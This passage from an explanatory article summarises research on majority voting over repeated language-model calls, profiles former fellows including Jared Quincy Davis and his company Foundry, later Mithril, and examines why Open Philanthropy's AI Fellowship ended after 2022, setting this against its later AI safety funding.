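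Tan finished a doctorate at MIT in 2025 and is now a Presidential Young Professor at the National University of Singapore (NUS), according to the NUS page *TAN Zhi Xuan*. Tan also works at A*STAR, a Singaporean government research agency, and leads a group that studies how people and AI systems cooperate. The A*STAR page *Tan Zhi Xuan* lists the 2025 journal version of the preferences paper and other 2025 work that applies Bayesian methods to language about what people know and believe.

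### When more votes make answers worse

Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so developers sometimes ask a question many times and take the most common answer. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found that with more votes, accuracy can rise at first and then fall.

The reason is that voting strengthens whatever answer the model already favors. Chen and colleagues call a question easy if the correct answer is the most likely one, and hard if some wrong answer is more likely. More votes help with easy questions and hurt with hard ones. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the model is right 70% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the other half:

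| Votes | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% | 56.8% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 24.7% | 58.4% |
| 101 | almost 100% | about 2% | about 51% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 50% |

With three votes, for example, the majority answer to an easy question is correct if all three votes are correct (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), for a total of 78.4%. Average accuracy peaks at 11 votes. Beyond that, more votes can raise accuracy only slightly on the easy questions but can still lower it a lot on the hard ones.

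With more than two possible answers, a model can be right less than half the time and still benefit from voting. If it gives the correct answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, the correct answer will win with enough votes.

The researchers tested this with GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice versions of four datasets. On high school physics, simple voting first improved accuracy and then reduced it. When the model discarded answers it judged wrong before the vote, accuracy on the same questions first fell and then rose. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and fewer questions would be hard for a better model, but the arithmetic applies to any model that makes the same mistake repeatedly.

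Chen and colleagues also showed how to estimate the best number of calls from a small sample of questions. The method requires the correct answers for that sample, so it is less useful for the problem that interested Burns, where nobody can check the answers. Both cases show that a model can be consistent and wrong. The paper doesn't cover tasks such as open-ended chat, where there are many acceptable answers and no obvious way to count votes.

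### From Foundry to Mithril

By the time that paper came out, Davis was running Foundry, a cloud-computing company for AI that he began building in late 2022, about a year and a half after winning the fellowship. He had worked at Google DeepMind, and as a Stanford student he had to use a spreadsheet to reserve time on shared graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI systems, according to TWIML's *Jared Quincy Davis*.

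*Introducing Foundry* (Davis, 2024) argues that the AI industry suffers more from unused chips than from a shortage of chips. Foundry would find idle capacity and make it easy to rent. The company came out of stealth in March 2024 with $80 million from investors and a valuation of $350 million (Garfinkle, 2024, *Foundry comes out of stealth with a $350 million valuation*). Lightspeed Venture Partners and Sequoia Capital were the lead investors, and customers included LG, KKR, Stanford and MIT.

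Foundry became Mithril in August 2025 and now calls itself an "omnicloud". It gathers computing capacity from many providers and sells it through one marketplace, at prices that change with supply. In March 2026 it launched a service that lets customers pause a job and rent out their reserved GPUs in return for credits. Mithril (2026) cites industry estimates that 20–60% of reserved GPU capacity sits unused at any time, though the company has an interest in a high figure.

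In *Mithril/ML Foundry*, a review for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Nishball and Patel rated Mithril "Underperforming" and questioned its business model. They argue that businesses rent more than 90% of cloud GPU capacity on long-term contracts, and that GPUs from different providers are not interchangeable because reliability, security and support vary so much. A marketplace that competes on hourly price leaves customers to deal with those differences. The reviewers thought Mithril could improve its rating quickly by fixing its most serious problems, such as a lack of modern GPUs. Mithril has since announced that it offers Nvidia's B200 chips, but that doesn't address the objection to its business model.

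Davis was still chief executive in March 2026, and Lightspeed's *Mithril* lists the company as private. He also chairs Foundry Institute, a nonprofit that tries to address gaps in access to computing power. It is unclear whether he finished his doctorate.

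## How the fellowship ended and what is known about why

The Open Phil AI Fellowship ended quietly. In October 2021, six months after naming the 2021 class, Open Philanthropy invited applications for another. Asya Bergal, the staff member who handled the fellowship by then, posted the call, which had a deadline of October 29. Open Philanthropy named eleven fellows in April 2022, and its grants database lists no later class.

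### The class of 2022

Five of the eleven fellows had also won doctoral fellowships from the Future of Life Institute, and the two funders split the cost of those five equally. Open Philanthropy's $1,840,000 therefore covered six fellows in full and five by half, the equivalent of 8.5 fellows. That is about $216,000 each, rather than the $167,000 found by dividing by eleven. Adam Gleave, one of the six, probably cost much less than the rest because he was already in the fifth year of his doctorate, when support normally stopped.

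At least six of the eleven fellows were trying to make AI systems do what people want or value. Others worked on topics less related to alignment. Daniel Kunin, for example, used tools from physics to study how neural networks learn.

The awards continued after the program ended. Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein were about to start their doctorates, so support through the fifth year would run until 2027. Cassidy Laidlaw deferred the fellowship until 2023.

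### No stated reason

Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving seems to have explained publicly why no class followed in 2023. The nearest thing to a staff comment is in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023), a public question session about a smaller fund that Bergal chaired. Speaking personally, Bergal wrote that Open Philanthropy had no open applications for direct work on AI safety at the time, though it still funded people and groups it found in other ways. Bergal added that many of Open Philanthropy's grantmakers were extremely short of time, but did not mention the fellowship.

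Applications closed on October 25 in 2019, according to Rutgers GradFund, on October 26 in 2020, according to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), and on October 29 in 2021. On that schedule, a call for a 2023 class would have gone out by October 2022, but there is no sign of one. Open Philanthropy had probably decided by then to skip at least a year, or had let the date pass without making a decision.

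### Who was left to run it

Staff turnover is the explanation that best fits these dates. Daniel Dewey, who had argued for the fellowship in 2017, first led the technical AI work. Catherine Olsson had joined by about 2019, and Nick Beckstead later ran the team, with Bergal working for it half-time. Dewey, Olsson and Beckstead all left for other jobs in 2021.

For a while nobody was in overall charge. Karnofsky handled the larger grants and Bergal the smaller ones, including the fellowship. Then Karnofsky turned to direct work on AI safety, and Bergal moved full-time to a team that tries to bring more people into the field. Ajeya Cotra, who had been a researcher at Open Philanthropy, began making technical grants in October 2022, when a new call was due. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the next month, and emergency grants to people and organizations that had relied on its money took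 up most of Cotra's time until late January 2023.

The shortage continued into October 2023, when a staff member said in a question session, Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), that the first alignment grantmakers had left and that it was hard to find technical people who wanted to make grants rather than do research.

But nobody has said that the fellowship stopped because there was no one to run it. The departures of 2021 can't be the whole explanation, since Open Philanthropy chose its largest class after all three people had left. Bergal's move is a more likely cause, but its exact date is unclear. A staff shortage also better explains why there was no call for applications in 2022 than why the program never came back, because Cotra was hiring by 2023.

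The fellowship arguably took a lot of work for the money it gave away. The 2021 awards came to only about $2,500 per application received. By 2023 Cotra had tens of millions of dollars to distribute and would have had good reason to look for larger grants first. This is my inference from the numbers, and Open Philanthropy has not said it.

### Open calls and career grants

Open Philanthropy was also changing how it found people to fund. Its review of the year, Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, describes a series of open calls, including ones for scholarships, student organizers, university courses and alignment projects. It does not mention the AI Fellowship, though Berger says the list of calls is incomplete.

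Later calls were more specific about the research eligible for funding. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) listed 21 research areas and offered about $40 million over five months. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, and projects would usually last six months to two years. New professors could also apply for money to start a lab.

People who wanted to build a career in the field could instead apply for Open Philanthropy's *Career Development and Transition Funding*, which Coefficient Giving was still running in May 2026. One of the program's examples of a suitable applicant is an undergraduate who wants to do a PhD in machine learning to help reduce the risks of advanced AI. Students can therefore still get funding for a doctorate, but this program is for people who want to work on catastrophic risks, whereas the fellowship was open to students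 working on any topic in AI.

That difference matters because the fellowship never paid mainly for safety research. Catherine Olsson, then on the staff, wrote that the fellows were "mostly not early-career 'AI safety' researchers". A funder that wanted more safety research for its money might well prefer project grants. But the 2022 class's research was already fairly close to alignment, and Open Philanthropy could have narrowed the fellowship instead of ending it.

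No document presents the open calls as a replacement for the fellowship, either. The Alignment Newsletter Podcast reported that Beckstead and Bergal had asked for proposals on four technical topics. Beckstead left in 2021, so that call must have started before Open Philanthropy chose its last class, and the two methods coexisted for a time. Staff could be explicit when a newer program replaced an older one. In *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, for example, Rose and Bergal name the 2021 call for outreach projects that their program helped replace.

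A staff answer in the 2023 question session suggests a return to Open Philanthropy's earlier practice of supporting students through their professors. Someone asked whether doctoral students in AI could already get funding without conditions. Staff replied that professors usually have to find money for each new student, so a grant to a lab lets it take on more students.

### Programs that closed with an explanation

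Open Philanthropy did explain why it closed the Century Fellowship, which gave people early in their careers at least $100,000 a year for two years. Like the AI Fellowship, it chose people rather than projects. Open Philanthropy had come to think that shorter grants, or grants for particular activities, made more sense in almost all cases, and that a separate program was therefore a less efficient use of staff time.

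Open Philanthropy described these considerations as mainly specific to the Century Fellowship, so they may not apply to the AI Fellowship. The Century Fellowship also accepted applications until September 2023, almost a year after the AI Fellowship had apparently missed its usual call. If Open Philanthropy had already turned against open-ended support for individuals in 2022, it is odd that it kept the more generous program going.

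Open Philanthropy handed most of the funding for university AI safety groups to Kairos, an organization that supports people entering the field. It generally wanted to move small grant programs elsewhere, and it thought Kairos could give student organizers more active help. It said its view of the groups' value had not changed. No organization took over the AI Fellowship in this way, and we can't infer why the fellowship ended from the reasons for the Kairos handover.

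Open Philanthropy posted a notice on the page for its *Technology Policy Fellowship* saying that the program is no longer running and pointing applicants to career funding, even though that program ended with less explanation than the AI Fellowship. The AI Fellowship has no similar notice, which might mean that Open Philanthropy never formally decided to close it, or that no one updated the web page.

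### The Future of Life Institute

By 2022, the same students could also get money from the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, which nearly match Open Philanthropy's terms, including five years of tuition and fees. Open Philanthropy might have concluded that it no longer needed its own program, especially once both funders had chosen five of the same people.

If that was the plan, the institute did not fill the gap. It lists eight doctoral fellows for 2022, three for 2023, and two each for 2024 and 2025. Counting students chosen by both programs once, the two programs selected fourteen students in 2022. In 2023 the total was three, all chosen by the institute.

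The institute's fellowship is also a poor substitute for students outside safety research. Work that makes AI systems generally more capable does not automatically qualify, nor does work on lesser harms such as car collisions. Mu's research on processing prompts with less compute would have been hard to fit within its scope.

The institute's fellows must also agree that if they join a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic within two years of completing the fellowship, they will donate half of their gross pay from that job, including stock options, to a charity acceptable to both sides. Bergal's call for the Open Phil fellowship listed no such condition. Under the institute's rule, Burns, who went from a doctorate to OpenAI, could have had to donate half of his pay there.

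The Future of Life Institute has since paused its own fellowship program. It did not take applications in the fall of 2026, and its *Fellowships* page says it wants to reassess the program's direction but gives no date for a return. The pause came four years after Open Philanthropy's last class, so it can't have influenced the decision to end that fellowship.

### The funding pause

In November 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to what it called "longtermist" grants, which were meant to improve the long-run future and included those on AI risk. FTX's foundation had been a major funder of the same kinds of work, and its collapse left many projects looking for money. Open Philanthropy's own assets had also lost almost half their value over the year.

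The pause came too late to explain why there was no call for applications in October. It also left existing calls open by default, although staff held off on judging most applications. The fall in assets began earlier and could have affected the decision. But Berger reports that longtermist grantmaking expanded significantly in 2022, while the fall in the market led Open Philanthropy to give less than planned to GiveWell's charities. The whole 2022 class cost less than 0.3% of the more than $650 million that Open Philanthropy recommended that year.

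The new standard for grants could have mattered more than the pause itself. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, announced that staff had ranked nearly all longtermist grants from the previous 18 months. Grants making up about 40% of the money would clearly have qualified under the new bar. Roughly another 30% would have qualified only under certain conditions, such as taking little time to investigate. Staff would also be wary of implying very long-term commitments to these conditional grants.

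The fellowship drew hundreds of applicants and promised up to five years of support, so it would have done badly on both counts. But this matters only if it fell in the conditional group, and Karnofsky did not publish the rankings of individual grants. The new bar could explain why the program did not return in 2023, but there is no evidence that it was the reason. Karnofsky also expected total longtermist funding to stay flat or rise.

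### Technical safety funding after 2022

It rose a great deal. The table separates grants for technical AI safety from a wider total that also includes security and efforts to bring people into the field.

| Year | Technical AI safety | Including security and field building |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about $25 million | not given |
| 2023 | about $25 million by October | not given |
| 2024 | $40 million | $168 million |
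| 2025 | over $150 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | not given | over $1 billion expected |

Open Philanthropy (2025) projected over $130 million in technical grants for 2025. The higher figure comes from MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page for people who want to train as grantmakers with the team. The wider totals come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). An outside estimate in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 AI safety grants somewhat higher, at about $400 million, probably because it counts more kinds of work.

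In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million across the wider portfolio, about forty times what all five classes of the fellowship had cost. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. A general shortage of money therefore can't explain why the fellowship has stayed closed in these years. Staff time is still scarce, though, and Coefficient Giving says this is the main limit on its impact.
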